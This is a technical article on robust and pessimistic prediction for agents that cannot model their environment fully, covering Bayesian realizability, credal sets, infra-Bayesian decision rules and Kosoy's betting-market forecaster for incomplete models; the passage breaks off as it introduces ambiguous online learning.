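# Pessimistic and robust prediction for agents that cannot model their whole environment

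## What the agent cannot model, and why one prior may not be enough

Pessimistic and robust prediction covers methods from learning theory and decision theory for agents that must forecast and act in a world they can describe only in part. A standard learning agent starts with a list of complete descriptions of its environment, assigns each a probability, and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. Robust methods relax the requirement that one of the descriptions be exactly right. Some use sets of probability distributions instead of single ones. Others plan for the worst world model that is still plausible given the data, or assume that an estimated model's error is bounded and plan for any error within that bound. The sets of distributions come from imprecise probability, an older field used in statistics, philosophy and economics. Researchers later adopted them in the theory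 of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward.

### The standard agent

An agent and its environment take turns. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$, which includes a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The record so far is the history:

$$h_t = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_t o_t$$

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action from the history, $a_{t+1} = \pi(h_t)$. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation, $\mu(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_{t+1})$. Together they fix a probability for every history. Since the interaction may never end, the theory usually discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 at each step, and the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is the expected discounted reward:

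$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right]$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ only keeps the total between 0 and 1. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of someone who knew the environment from the start:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}_{\mu} - V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Learning results often concern the limit in which $\gamma$ approaches 1. A very patient agent can go through a long period of trial and error and still do well, provided that it can recover from every early mistake.

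The agent does not know $\mu$. A Bayesian agent therefore keeps a class of candidate environments, gives each candidate $\nu$ a prior weight $w(\nu)$, and forecasts with the weighted average, or Bayesian mixture:

$$\xi(o \mid h, a) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, \nu(o \mid h, a)$$

After each observation, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The mixture is itself an environment, so the agent can choose the policy with the highest value in it.

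### What can be missing

An agent may not know a fact because it has not yet made enough observations. For example, an agent that has just begun to toss a coin does not know the coin's bias, but more tosses will reveal it.

Other facts never appear in the data. An agent that took the left-hand path does not find out what reward the right-hand path would have given that day. Two hypotheses that differ only on that point predict the same observations, so their relative weights stay where the prior set them, and no evidence can correct them.

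Facts can also be too complex for the agent to represent. Their effects may reach it at every step, yet no candidate it can compute gives those effects the right probabilities. The usual example is the behaviour of a second agent that reasons as hard as the first. *Embedded World-Models* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2018), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a purely mathematical version, in which an agent might know the exact laws and starting state of its world and still be unable to work out what follows from them. The standard theory excludes this case because an ideal Bayesian knows every consequence of its beliefs.

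Bayesian learning copes well with what the agent has not yet observed. Most of the trouble comes from complexity.

### The case for a single prior

The assumption that does the work is realizability, which game theorists call the grain of truth: the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, with some positive prior weight, however small. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 what follows from it. Fix a policy, and let $A$ range over all events in the agent's future, including events about the whole infinite sequence to come. Then, with probability one under the true environment,

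$$\sup_{A} \left| \xi(A \mid h_t) - \mu(A \mid h_t) \right| \to 0.$$

Merging of opinions means that the agent's forecasts become as good as those of someone who knew which hypothesis was true. This can happen even if the agent never discovers which one it is and gave it a prior weight of only one in a billion.

A Bayesian can make the realizability assumption seem mild by enlarging the class. The most ambitious choice is the Solomonoff prior, which assigns each output the probability that a universal computer would produce it when fed random bits. It gives positive weight to every process that a program with access to coin flips could generate. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, plans with this prior. Realizability then fails only if no program describes the world's probabilities, which few people would expect.

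The defence can go further and drop realizability altogether, as MIRI points out. Think of the hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts in proportion to their weights. The mixture gives any sequence of observations $x$ at least the probability $w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$, since $\nu$ is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms,

$$-\ln \xi(x) \;\le\; -\ln \nu(x) + \ln \frac{1}{w(\nu)}.$$

The left side is the agent's total logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what occurs. An expert with an initial weight of one in a million can therefore beat the agent by at most 13.8 units of loss over all time, whether or not any expert is right. On this reading, AIXI need not assume that the world is computable, because it never falls far behind any computable predictor.

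When the truth is outside the hypothesis class, the posterior can still converge on the best hypothesis in the class, for instance the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This is the hypothesis whose average logarithmic loss exceeds that of the truth by the least. *Model Specification and Efficient Truth Convergence* (Fuchs, 2026) presents this result alongside the merging theorem.

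Much of this case is sound, but merging holds only along the policy that the agent follows, so an agent can merge perfectly and still be wrong about what other actions would bring. The philosopher Gordon Belot separately objects that convergence theorems require a Bayesian to be certain that its own opinions will converge. *Bayesian Humility* (2022) replies that this objection has no force against Bayesians who do not require countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events must sum to the probability that one of them occurs. Dropping the rule lets the agent doubt that its opinions will converge, but does not help it forecast in worlds where they don't.

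A more serious problem is that the loss bound covers only predictions, and the known optimality results for AIXI's actions assume realizability. One result assumes that the environment is drawn from the Solomonoff distribution itself. Another covers a variant of AIXI that acts somewhat at random, in environments that behave like a program with access to coin flips. According to MIRI, nobody knows whether AIXI performs well without realizability.

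### When no hypothesis is true

A small example shows how badly a sound updating rule can perform. An agent observes repeated tosses of a fair coin. It starts with equal weights on two hypotheses, one that the probability of heads is 0.2 on every toss and the other that it is 0.8.

A head is four times as probable under the 0.8 hypothesis as under the 0.2 hypothesis, so each head multiplies the odds for the 0.8 hypothesis by 4 and each tail divides them by 4. The log-odds follow an unbiased random walk, rising or falling by $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$ with equal probability at each toss. After 100 tosses, their standard deviation is $10 \ln 4 \approx 13.9$, which corresponds to odds of $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. A run of 55 heads and 45 tails produces these odds in favour of the 0.8 hypothesis, even though it is false. An imbalance at least that large, in either direction, occurs in about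 37 percent of runs.

The agent forecasts correctly only when the numbers of heads and tails are equal, which happens about 8 percent of the time after 100 tosses. With 51 heads and 49 tails, it puts the chance of another head at 0.76. More data make its forecasts worse, because the gap between heads and tails tends to grow as the tosses accumulate. The gap also returns to zero infinitely often, so the agent keeps swinging between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

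The guarantees of the previous section all hold here, but they do not ensure good predictions. The agent's total loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than $\ln 2$, but each hypothesis loses on average about 0.22 more per toss than the true probability would, and in the long run so does the agent. The posterior has no best hypothesis to converge on, because the two are equally far from the truth. If the 0.8 is changed to 0.7, the posterior does converge, but on 0.7, which is still wrong. An agent sure of the 0.8 hypothesis would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar on heads, although the ticket is worth only 50 cents.

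QuantEcon's *Incorrect Models*, an economics lecture on learning about wages, describes the same structure. Nature chooses between two wage distributions anew in every period, while one type of agent assumes that nature chose once, before the first period, and has used the same distribution ever since. The fair coin is an exact example, because tossing it is equivalent to choosing between a 0.2 coin and a 0.8 coin with equal probability before every toss.

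The obvious repair is to add more hypotheses. If the agent considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, its forecast follows Laplace's rule, which gives the next toss a probability of heads of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses. This agent handles the fair coin well. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, shows how it forecasts sequences that are not coin tosses. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the forecast tends to one half, which misses the pattern but is tolerable. If the sequence consists of 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, the forecast never becomes tolerable. After the first seven outcomes, the agent gives heads a probability of two thirds, and eight tails follow. At the end of each run, it favours that run's outcome by about two to one, but the next run is twice as long and consists entirely of the other outcome.

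One can add the doubling pattern too, but this process can never finish. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018) shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence of bits, where "learn" means that from some point on it makes no more errors. For any computable predictor, there is a program that runs the predictor on the sequence so far and then outputs the opposite of its prediction. The predictor is wrong about this sequence at every step, and the program is only a fixed number of symbols longer than the predictor. If complexity is the length of the shortest program, a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must therefore have complexity of at least about $n$ itself. The same argument applies to probabilistic forecasts, since the program can always output the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. Measuring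 complexity by running time doesn't avoid the problem either, because flipping a bit takes almost no time.

Bayesian agents have a corresponding limit, which Gelb calls irreflexivity. An agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself. It has to run all its hypotheses and compare them, so it is more complex than any of them, and a world that contains the agent is more complex still. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, said that Bayesian agents hold a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". Every hypothesis they have is of low complexity, so they assign this belief probability one, and no evidence can change it.

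The argument proves less than it may seem to. Legg also shows that very simple predictors can learn some enormously complex sequences. For example, a program that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in zeros, however intricate its opening. But a small predictor cannot be guaranteed to learn every sequence up to a complexity above its own. In a comment under Gelb's post, a reader raises a related objection. Suppose an unknown rule labels graphs either with the size of their largest clique (a set of points all joined to one another) or with the size of their largest independent set (no two joined). No efficient learner can compute either rule in general. But a learner that may choose its own examples can submit a fully connected graph with $n$ points and identify the rule from the label, which is $n$ for the clique rule and 1 for the other. So a learner can identify a hypothesis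 that it cannot simulate. The reply in the same thread is that such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that one could write down a class, feasibly learn it, and trust it to contain an exact description of the universe. This is a judgement of plausibility, though a reasonable one. The learner in the example also still cannot forecast the label of the next large graph, even after it has identified the rule.

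Other agents make the difficulty worse. MIRI notes that in a game, realizability can be inconsistent as well as unrealistic. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each predict the other better than chance and each play to win, their models contradict each other. Reflective oracles avoid this inconsistency. They are idealised devices that answer questions about machines that themselves consult the oracle, and they randomise wherever a definite answer would produce a paradox. Agents equipped with them can hold correct hypotheses about one another, but need unlimited computing power.

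Without realizability, MIRI expects trouble for any aim beyond bounded predictive loss. The agent's stated probabilities may not match frequencies, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may misidentify causes. Kosoy mentions on AXRP that some guarantees return if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stationary pattern, but she considers that assumption too strong for realistic cases.

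### Sets of distributions

The alternative is to let a hypothesis leave things out. For example, an agent may know only that an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and that at most 25 are red. The probability $p$ of drawing red is then between 0 and 0.25, and the agent has no grounds for thinking one value in that range more likely than another. Uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. It differs from ordinary chance, which is the uncertainty about the draw once the urn's contents are fixed.

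A credal set represents both. It is a closed, convex, non-empty set of probability distributions, all of which the agent treats as possible. For the urn it contains every distribution with $p$ between 0 and 0.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) offers the picture of a committee, with each distribution as the opinion of one member. To evaluate a bet cautiously, the agent takes its lower expectation, the smallest expected value over the credal set $C$:

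$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{C}[f] = \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_{P}[f]$$

A bet that pays 1 if the ball is black has expected value $1-p$, which is smallest at $p = 0.25$, so its lower expectation is 0.75. A bet that pays 1 on red has lower expectation 0, because there may be no red balls. The two lower expectations add up to 0.75, although one of the bets is certain to pay. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the 26 possible contents would value the bets at 0.875 and 0.125, which sum to 1. The shortfall of 0.25 equals the width of the range of possible values of $p$. It disappears if the agent holds both bets, because together they pay 1 whatever $p$ is.

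Strictly, an urn of 100 balls allows only 26 values of $p$, from 0 to 0.25 in steps of 0.01, and a set of 26 points is not convex. Adding the values between them makes the set convex and changes nothing for an agent that chooses by the worst case. Each added distribution is a weighted average of the original ones, so a bet's expected value under it is the same weighted average of the original expected values and cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Every bet and policy therefore keeps the same lower expectation, and their ranking does not change.

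Under some decision rules, making the set of distributions convex changes which options are permitted. In the earlier example, the agent had two hypotheses about the coin's probability of heads, 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose it can now choose between a bet that pays a dollar on heads, a bet that pays a dollar on tails, and 60 cents for certain. A rule that permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set excludes the 60 cents, because each hypothesis makes one of the bets worth 80 cents. Adding the mixture that gives heads probability 0.5 makes the 60 cents permissible. The worst-case rule picks the 60 cents with or without the mixture.

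Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Kosoy why an agent shouldn't put a prior over the members of the credal set and average them. She answered with the example of an infinite sequence of bits. An agent may suspect that every even-numbered bit is 0 and have no idea about the odd ones, which could be uncomputable. The credal set of all distributions that make the even bits 0 expresses exactly this suspicion. Any average over the set is a single distribution, which also assigns probabilities to the odd bits, and those probabilities will probably be wrong. An agent with several such partial hypotheses can put ordinary prior weights on them, and forecasting theorems describe precisely how it learns the ones that hold.

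People seem to make choices of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem due to Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many subjects would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet against red than against blue. No single probability distribution supports both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Lower expectations support both. If a winning bet pays 1, the lower expectation is 1/3 for betting on red and 0 for betting on blue, and it is 2/3 for betting against red and 1/3 for betting against blue. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain the choices differently. In ordinary life a person who offers a bet often has some advantage, and subjects may reason as if someone could manipulate the odds. A game-theoretic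 model of this reasoning yields the same pattern with precise probabilities.

### Betting against a predictor

That explanation bears directly on Gelb's argument that Bayesian agents are inadequate. The argument is meant as a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss.

There are two yes-or-no questions, and each has probability one half of the answer yes, independently of the other. A powerful predictor called Omega decides which of them to ask. Bob, a Bayesian, may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins 1.10 dollars and a wrong one loses 1 dollar. Bob has a joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's selection, and he assumes that his bet has no influence on the truth. Whichever question he hears, at least one of its answers has probability one half or more by his lights, so he values the better side at 0.05 dollars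 or more. He always bets. But his two planned answers are both right with probability only 1/4. In every other case Omega can find a question that he will get wrong, and does. Bob's expected payoff per round is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1.10) - \tfrac{3}{4}(1) = -0.475 .$$

Ingrid, Gelb's infra-Bayesian, uses a credal set that contains every joint distribution of the kind Bob considered, covering every way Omega could select. For any pair of answers, the set includes a distribution whose selection rule makes betting lose on average. Declining is worth 0 under every distribution in the set, so Ingrid declines.

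Bob loses money, but this is not a Dutch book in the strict sense, because he wins one round in four. Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, consider an agent that learns about a state of the world from noisy signals and bets after each one. If the agent updates by Bayes' rule, no system of bets can guarantee that it loses, even when it has the wrong probabilities for the signals given the state. But when those probabilities are wrong, a bookmaker can make it lose on average whatever the state is, and the only protection is to update with the correct ones. They illustrate this with a variant of the Monty Hall game, in which a contestant misjudges how the host chose which door to open. Bob makes the same type of mistake, because the question Omega asks is a signal about the answers and he misjudges how Omega chose it.

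The example depends little on Omega's near-magical powers. Bob breaks even if he wins 1 bet in 2.1, about 47.6 percent. An Omega that selected at random in nine rounds out of ten, and against Bob in the tenth, would bring him almost to that point, and selecting against him any more often would make him lose money. Catonini and Lanzani likewise find that the bookmaker can be somewhat misinformed, as long as the agent's error is large enough by comparison.

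Bob's use of a single prior may not be what defeats him. An environment in which any bet wins with probability 1/4 and declining pays nothing is valid in the sense defined at the outset, and very simple. A Bayesian agent that gave it a prior weight of one in a thousand, and the rest to honest selection, would typically decline after a few dozen rounds of losses, as Ingrid does. Bob cannot use this hypothesis because he insists that his answer makes no difference to his chances. Gelb anticipates this move and holds that Bob must either accept an odd causal structure or go on losing. The structure may not be so odd, since Bob's answer does not affect what is true, only which question a good predictor will ask him.

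On this reading, the target is causal decision theory, the view that an agent should weigh only what its choice can bring about and treat a prediction already made as fixed. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) makes the same attack without using credal sets. In its "adversarial offer", a buyer may buy at most one of two boxes, priced at 1 dollar each, and the seller has put 3 dollars in every box he expects the buyer to leave. At least one box must contain money, so a causal reasoner gives one of them a chance of at least one half, values it at 1.50 dollars or more, and buys it. If the seller predicts correctly three times in four, the box is worth only 75 cents on average, less than its price. It is an open question whether anyone could face such an offer, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), an analysis of Newcomb's problem,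 raises the possibility that the adversarial offer and related cases cannot arise.

Ingrid's advantage is that she does not need to have thought of the right hypothesis about Omega. Her disadvantage is that she also refuses to bet when Omega is harmless. If Omega picks the questions by tossing a coin, each bet she turns down is worth 5 cents on average. Her own rule can also do better than declining. If she could answer by tossing a coin that Omega cannot foresee, she would be right half the time however Omega selected the questions, and the lower expectation of betting would be 5 cents. Refusing is the cautious choice only against a predictor that can foresee her coin tosses or punish her for randomizing.

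## Forecasting with models that describe only part of the world

The simplest use of credal sets is in pure prediction, where the agent observes a sequence and takes no actions. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) starts from the idea that an environment can be too complex to model and still have a few simple features, which a good forecaster should learn however the rest of the environment behaves. Its example is a sequence of bits, numbered from 0, in which each odd-numbered bit copies the bit before it. The even-numbered bits are unrestricted and could come from a coin, a program too slow for the forecaster to run, or an opponent who reads the forecasts.

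A Bayesian mixture can lose such a rule even when one of its hypotheses states it correctly. Suppose that under hypothesis A the even-numbered bits are fair coin tosses and the odd-numbered bits are copies, while under hypothesis B every bit is independently 1 with probability 0.9. In fact the copying rule holds, and of the first 100 pairs 95 are 11 and five are 00. Hypothesis A gives every pair a probability of 0.5. Hypothesis B gives 0.81 to each 11 and 0.01 to each 00. The evidence favours B by a factor of

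$$\frac{0.81^{95} \times 0.01^{5}}{0.5^{100}} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{11}.$$

Starting from equal priors, the mixture now makes almost the same forecasts as B. When the next even-numbered bit is 0, the mixture gives its copy only a 10 percent chance of being 0. Hypothesis A was right about the copies but wrong about the coin tosses, and its single posterior weight combines its performance on both.

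### What the theorem guarantees

Kosoy defines an incomplete model as a convex set $M$ of probability distributions over infinite sequences. The true distribution $\mu$ satisfies the model if it belongs to $M$. An ordinary hypothesis is the special case in which $M$ contains a single distribution. The copying model contains every distribution under which the copies occur with probability one, so it places no restriction on the even-numbered bits. Several incomplete models can be true of the same sequence, such as one about the copies and another about how often 1 occurs.

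After the first $n$ observations, $x_{:n}$, the forecaster announces a distribution $F_n(x_{:n})$ over the infinite sequences that begin with them. The model $M$ is also updated on these observations, to $M_n(x_{:n})$. When each observation has finitely many possible values, $M_n(x_{:n})$ contains every member of $M$ that gave $x_{:n}$ positive probability, conditioned on $x_{:n}$, and the limits of these conditional distributions.

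The theorem says that for any countable class of incomplete models there is one forecaster that works for all of them. Whichever model $M$ in the class the truth $\mu$ satisfies, with probability one under $\mu$,

$$d_n\big(F_n(x_{:n}),\, M_n(x_{:n})\big) \to 0,$$

where $d_n$ is the distance from the forecast to the nearest member of the set. A forecaster with this property is a robust predictor. The theorem promises something only if the truth satisfies at least one model in the class, which is partial realizability, but the rest of the truth can be as complex as it likes. It can even react to the forecasts. Once the forecaster is a fixed rule, that rule and an opponent's strategy together generate some distribution over sequences, and if the opponent leaves the copies alone, this distribution belongs to the copying model.

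In the copying example, the forecast probability that the two bits in a pair will match tends to 1, both for the current pair and for the pair any fixed number of places ahead. The forecaster may never be able to reliably predict whether a pair will be 00 or 11. Since its forecast is a single distribution, it still has to assign a probability to each, and the copying model doesn't constrain how it splits the probability between them.

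Another of Kosoy's examples restricts probabilities rather than ruling out outcomes. Each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and the model requires each symbol to have probability at least 0.1 at every step. This model covers any process seen through a sensor that, with probability 0.3, reports a symbol picked uniformly at random instead of the real one. Even if the real state is always 1, the observations 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. A forecaster that has learned the model will not, in the long run, assign probability 0.98 to any symbol, however regular the process behind the sensor looks.

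### The betting market

The proof treats the forecast as a list of prices. A gambler is a rule that looks at the observations and forecasts so far and places a bet. The size of the bet may depend on the current forecast $P$, as long as it does so continuously. If the bet pays $\beta(P,x)$ when the sequence turns out to be $x$, the gambler pays for it the price that the forecast implies and nets

$$\beta(P,x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P}\left[\beta(P,x')\right].$$

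Every bet is therefore fair under the forecast's probabilities. If the forecast gives 1 a probability of 0.7, a contract that pays a dollar if the outcome is 1 costs 70 cents.

In the simplest case, one gambler bets on one bit. At price $p$ the gambler buys $S(p)$ contracts on 1, or sells them if $S(p)$ is negative, and nets $S(p)(y-p)$ when the bit is $y$. The forecaster knows the function $S$ and looks for a price at which the gambler cannot win. If $S$ is zero at some price, the forecaster announces that price and the gambler stakes nothing. For $S(p) = 0.7 - p$, that price is 0.7. If $S$ is positive at every price, the forecaster announces 1, so that each contract costs a dollar and never returns more. If $S$ is negative at every price, it announces 0. When $S$ is continuous, one of these three cases must hold, because a continuous function that is neither always positive nor always negative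 is zero somewhere.

For whole sequences, the forecaster needs a distribution $P$ that puts all its probability on the sequences where $\beta(P,\cdot)$ is largest. The price of the bet then equals its largest possible payoff, so no sequence gives the gambler a profit. This condition is circular because the bet depends on $P$, but the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan fixed-point theorem guarantees that a suitable $P$ exists.

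Kosoy next merges many gamblers into one. She gives each gambler a budget and shrinks any bet that could exceed it. She then adds up the bets, weighting those of gambler $k$ in proportion to $1/(k+1)^2$ so that the total possible loss stays finite. The forecaster sets prices at which the merged gambler never makes a profit. If one gambler's winnings grew without limit, the bounded losses of the others could not offset them, and the merged gambler would profit. So no gambler that keeps its debts bounded can win an unlimited amount.

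Each incomplete model now gets its own gamblers. A gambler bets only when the forecast's distance $r$ from the convex set $M_n(x_{:n})$ exceeds a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The Hahn–Banach separation theorem, which says roughly that a flat surface fits between a convex set and a point outside it, then supplies a bet whose expected payoff is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}r(r-\varepsilon)$ higher under every member of the set than under the forecast. If the model is true, the set contains the true conditional distribution, so the bet has a positive expected profit. In the copying example, if the last even-numbered bit was 1 and the forecast gives another 1 a probability of 0.7, the gambler buys contracts on 1 at 70 cents and gains 30 cents on each. With the noisy sensor, a forecast of 0.04 for symbol 0 lets the gambler pay 4 cents for a contract worth at least 10.

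The sensor gambler loses most of its bets, so a positive expected profit alone does not rule out ruin. The proof therefore uses two further conditions. The expected profit on each bet is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. And because bets on the distant future take a long time to settle, the gambler places a new one only when the combined value of its earlier bets is almost certain, to within one unit. Under these conditions, with probability one, the gambler's losses stay bounded, and if its total stake were infinite, its winnings would be too. Infinite winnings are impossible in this market, so the total stake is finite, the bets shrink to zero, and the forecast ends up within $\varepsilon$ of the model. Kosoy includes a gambler for each tolerance $\varepsilon = 1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on. This keeps the number of gamblers countable, and together they drive the distance between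 forecast and model to zero.

For the copying rule, we can bound the number of errors. Suppose the gamblers start with one dollar in total, and one cent of it belongs to a copying gambler. Before each odd-numbered bit, this gambler spends all its capital on contracts that pay if the bit is a copy. (A cap on its purchases at very low prices keeps the bet continuous.) At a price of $p$, this multiplies its capital by $1/p$. The gamblers' total wealth never grows, so the copying gambler can never have more than a dollar, which is 100 times its initial capital. Since $(1/0.9)^{44}$ is more than 100, the forecast gives the copy a probability of 0.9 or less at most 43 times in the infinite sequence. The initial cent works like a prior weight of 0.01 in a Bayesian mixture, except that the even-numbered bits cannot reduce it.

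### What the guarantee leaves open

The general theorem gives no such count. It proves that the forecasts converge and that a suitable forecaster exists, but it gives neither a rate of convergence nor a program for the forecaster. Kosoy does not analyze how much computation the forecaster would need. Later work on choosing actions proved finite-time guarantees, using an estimator with a pessimistic bettor.

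The meaning of convergence also depends on the metric. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their expected values for any bounded, slowly varying function, where "slowly" depends on which sequences count as close. With a fixed metric on sequences, the theorem would be trivial, because all the sequences that remain possible share a longer opening as the history grows. They would all eventually count as close, and any forecast consistent with the past would converge. Kosoy therefore rescales the metric at every step. In the copying example, two sequences that share the history and first differ at position $m$ are $2^{n-m}$ apart, so a disagreement about the next bit counts fully and one that begins ten bits later counts about a thousandth as much. The choice of metric determines how far ahead the forecasts must be reliable, and a different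 choice can require a different forecaster.

This kind of convergence is weaker than the merging of opinions that a Bayesian gets under realizability, which covers all future events at once. For example, a forecaster might, after $n$ observations, give each future copy an independent $1/n$ chance of failing. Its distance from the copying model tends to zero, so it becomes reliable about the next thousand copies. But it always gives probability zero to the event that every future copy succeeds, because with infinitely many independent chances of failure, at least one copy almost surely fails. Every distribution in the model gives that event probability one.

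A broad model also gives only a weak guarantee. The Bayesian in the earlier example watched a fair coin with only the hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8. An incomplete model could instead allow the probability of heads on each toss, given the past, to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The fair coin satisfies this model, but the theorem only requires forecasts to approach that range, and the Bayesian's forecasts already meet that requirement because they never left it. Conditioning doesn't narrow the range either, because it keeps every distribution in the model that gave the history positive probability, however badly that distribution predicted.

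The remedy is to add narrower models. If the class contains a model for every range with rational endpoints, the forecast for the next toss must approach every range that contains the coin's true bias, and so it approaches the bias itself. These ranges are countable but work for every bias, including irrational ones, whereas a countable list of exact biases would leave out most biases.

### Where the method comes from

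The argument for a single bit is older and appears in *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005). In the paper's game, a gambler called Skeptic starts with one unit of capital and bets at the forecaster's odds, never risking debt. Skeptic's capital measures how bad the forecasts are. If the forecasts are the true conditional probabilities, the chance that the capital ever reaches $C$ is at most $1/C$. Any law of probability yields a forecasting method if it can be written as a continuous betting strategy that makes Skeptic rich when the law fails. The forecaster chooses forecasts against which the strategy cannot win, so the law holds for them whatever the data.

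How good the forecasts are depends on which strategies the forecaster has to defeat. Vovk and colleagues begin with one that tests only whether forecasts and outcomes agree on average. The forecaster can defeat it by announcing 1 whenever the outcomes so far add up to more than the forecasts, and 0 whenever they add up to less. The accumulated error never exceeds 1, but the forecasts are useless. A more demanding strategy bets separately on the occasions when the forecast is near each possible value. To defeat this strategy, the forecaster must be calibrated, which means that events it forecasts at about 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time.

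One test ran a simplified version of the calibrated method on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule. During the zeros, its probability for a 1 fell fairly quickly, whereas Laplace's rule would still give a probability of about a quarter after all 1,000. When the ones began, the method's probability rose again, staying around one half for a while. Kosoy's forecaster likewise depends on its gamblers, and a pattern that no gambler bets on may never affect its forecasts.

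The requirement that bets vary continuously with the forecast matters because of a counterexample by the statistician Philip Dawid, in which each bit is 1 if the forecast for it is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. No deterministic forecaster is calibrated on this sequence, since every forecast below 0.5 is followed by a 1 and every other forecast by a 0. The defensive forecaster's forecasts converge to 0.5. A gambler who could bet one way at 0.4999 and the other way at 0.5 would still make money, but a continuous strategy cannot switch so abruptly. A forecaster that randomizes can also withstand discontinuous strategies. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, derives this version from the continuous one by smearing the gambler's bets until they vary continuously with the forecast.

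Earlier work had also covered forecasts of more than one bit. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Takemura with a 2004 proof that the forecaster can stop Skeptic's capital from growing when the outcomes come from any compact metric space, such as the space of infinite bit sequences. These games settle the bets at the end of each round. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, likewise treats only forecasts of the next observation. Kosoy's forecasts cover the infinite future, so her gamblers must wait for old bets to settle. Her main addition is the gambler that represents an incomplete model.

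She took the market itself from logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be certain of the answer already, because it follows from arithmetic. The paper proposes a weaker standard, in which the reasoner's probability for each statement is the price of a contract that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited loss.

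Many good properties follow from this one condition. For example, if a contract's price kept oscillating, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so prices must converge. *Logical Induction* (2016) constructs a computable logical inductor from three parts that closely match Kosoy's: one sets prices by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, one holds each trader to a budget, and one combines infinitely many traders into a single trader. Kosoy replaces the mathematical statements with sequences of observations, which can be random.

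She first proposed using the idea in an agent that would choose its policy by ordinary expected utility but take its probabilities from an inner prediction market instead of an updated prior. The aim was long-term planning. Methods that assume nothing about the truth usually guarantee only short-term forecasts, because long-term ones take too long to check. A Bayesian that has learned the true hypothesis can forecast arbitrarily far ahead, but this requires realizability. A market that had learned a simple incomplete model could forecast far ahead on the points the model covers, and the agent could plan around those forecasts. The proposal left open how the agent should explore, which prediction alone cannot determine.

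The most similar setting in machine learning is sleeping experts, which *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) traces to 1997 work by Blum and by Freund and others. Each expert forecasts in some rounds and abstains, or is "asleep", in the rest. The learner's regret against an expert counts only the rounds in which that expert was awake, as *Online Learning* (2019) explains. An expert on copying would be awake for each odd-numbered bit. *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, by Freund, Schapire and colleagues, studies algorithms of this multiplicative kind, whose performance declines only logarithmically with the number of experts. The copying gambler's limit of 43 errors likewise depends on the logarithm of its initial share.

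Kosoy notes that her copying example is a case of sleeping experts when only the next bit is being predicted. Incomplete models can also specialize in a property of the observation. If the possible observations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a model can predict that the next one will be odd without predicting whether it will be 1 or 3.

### Predictions that are themselves sets

In the market, the models are sets but the forecast is a single distribution. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) lets the prediction be a set as well. She leaves out probabilities for simplicity, which makes it possible to count mistakes over a finite number of rounds.

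In each round the learner receives an instance $x$, predicts a set $\alpha$ of labels, and then sees one label $y$. A hypothesis $h$ assigns to each instance the set $h(x)$ of labels that can occur. The laws of physics, for example, limit where a car can be in a second's time but leave the exact position to the driver. One hypothesis in the class, $h^*$, is true, in the sense that every label the learner sees belongs to $h^*(x)$. A prediction is correct if

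$$y \in \alpha \subseteq h^*(x).$$

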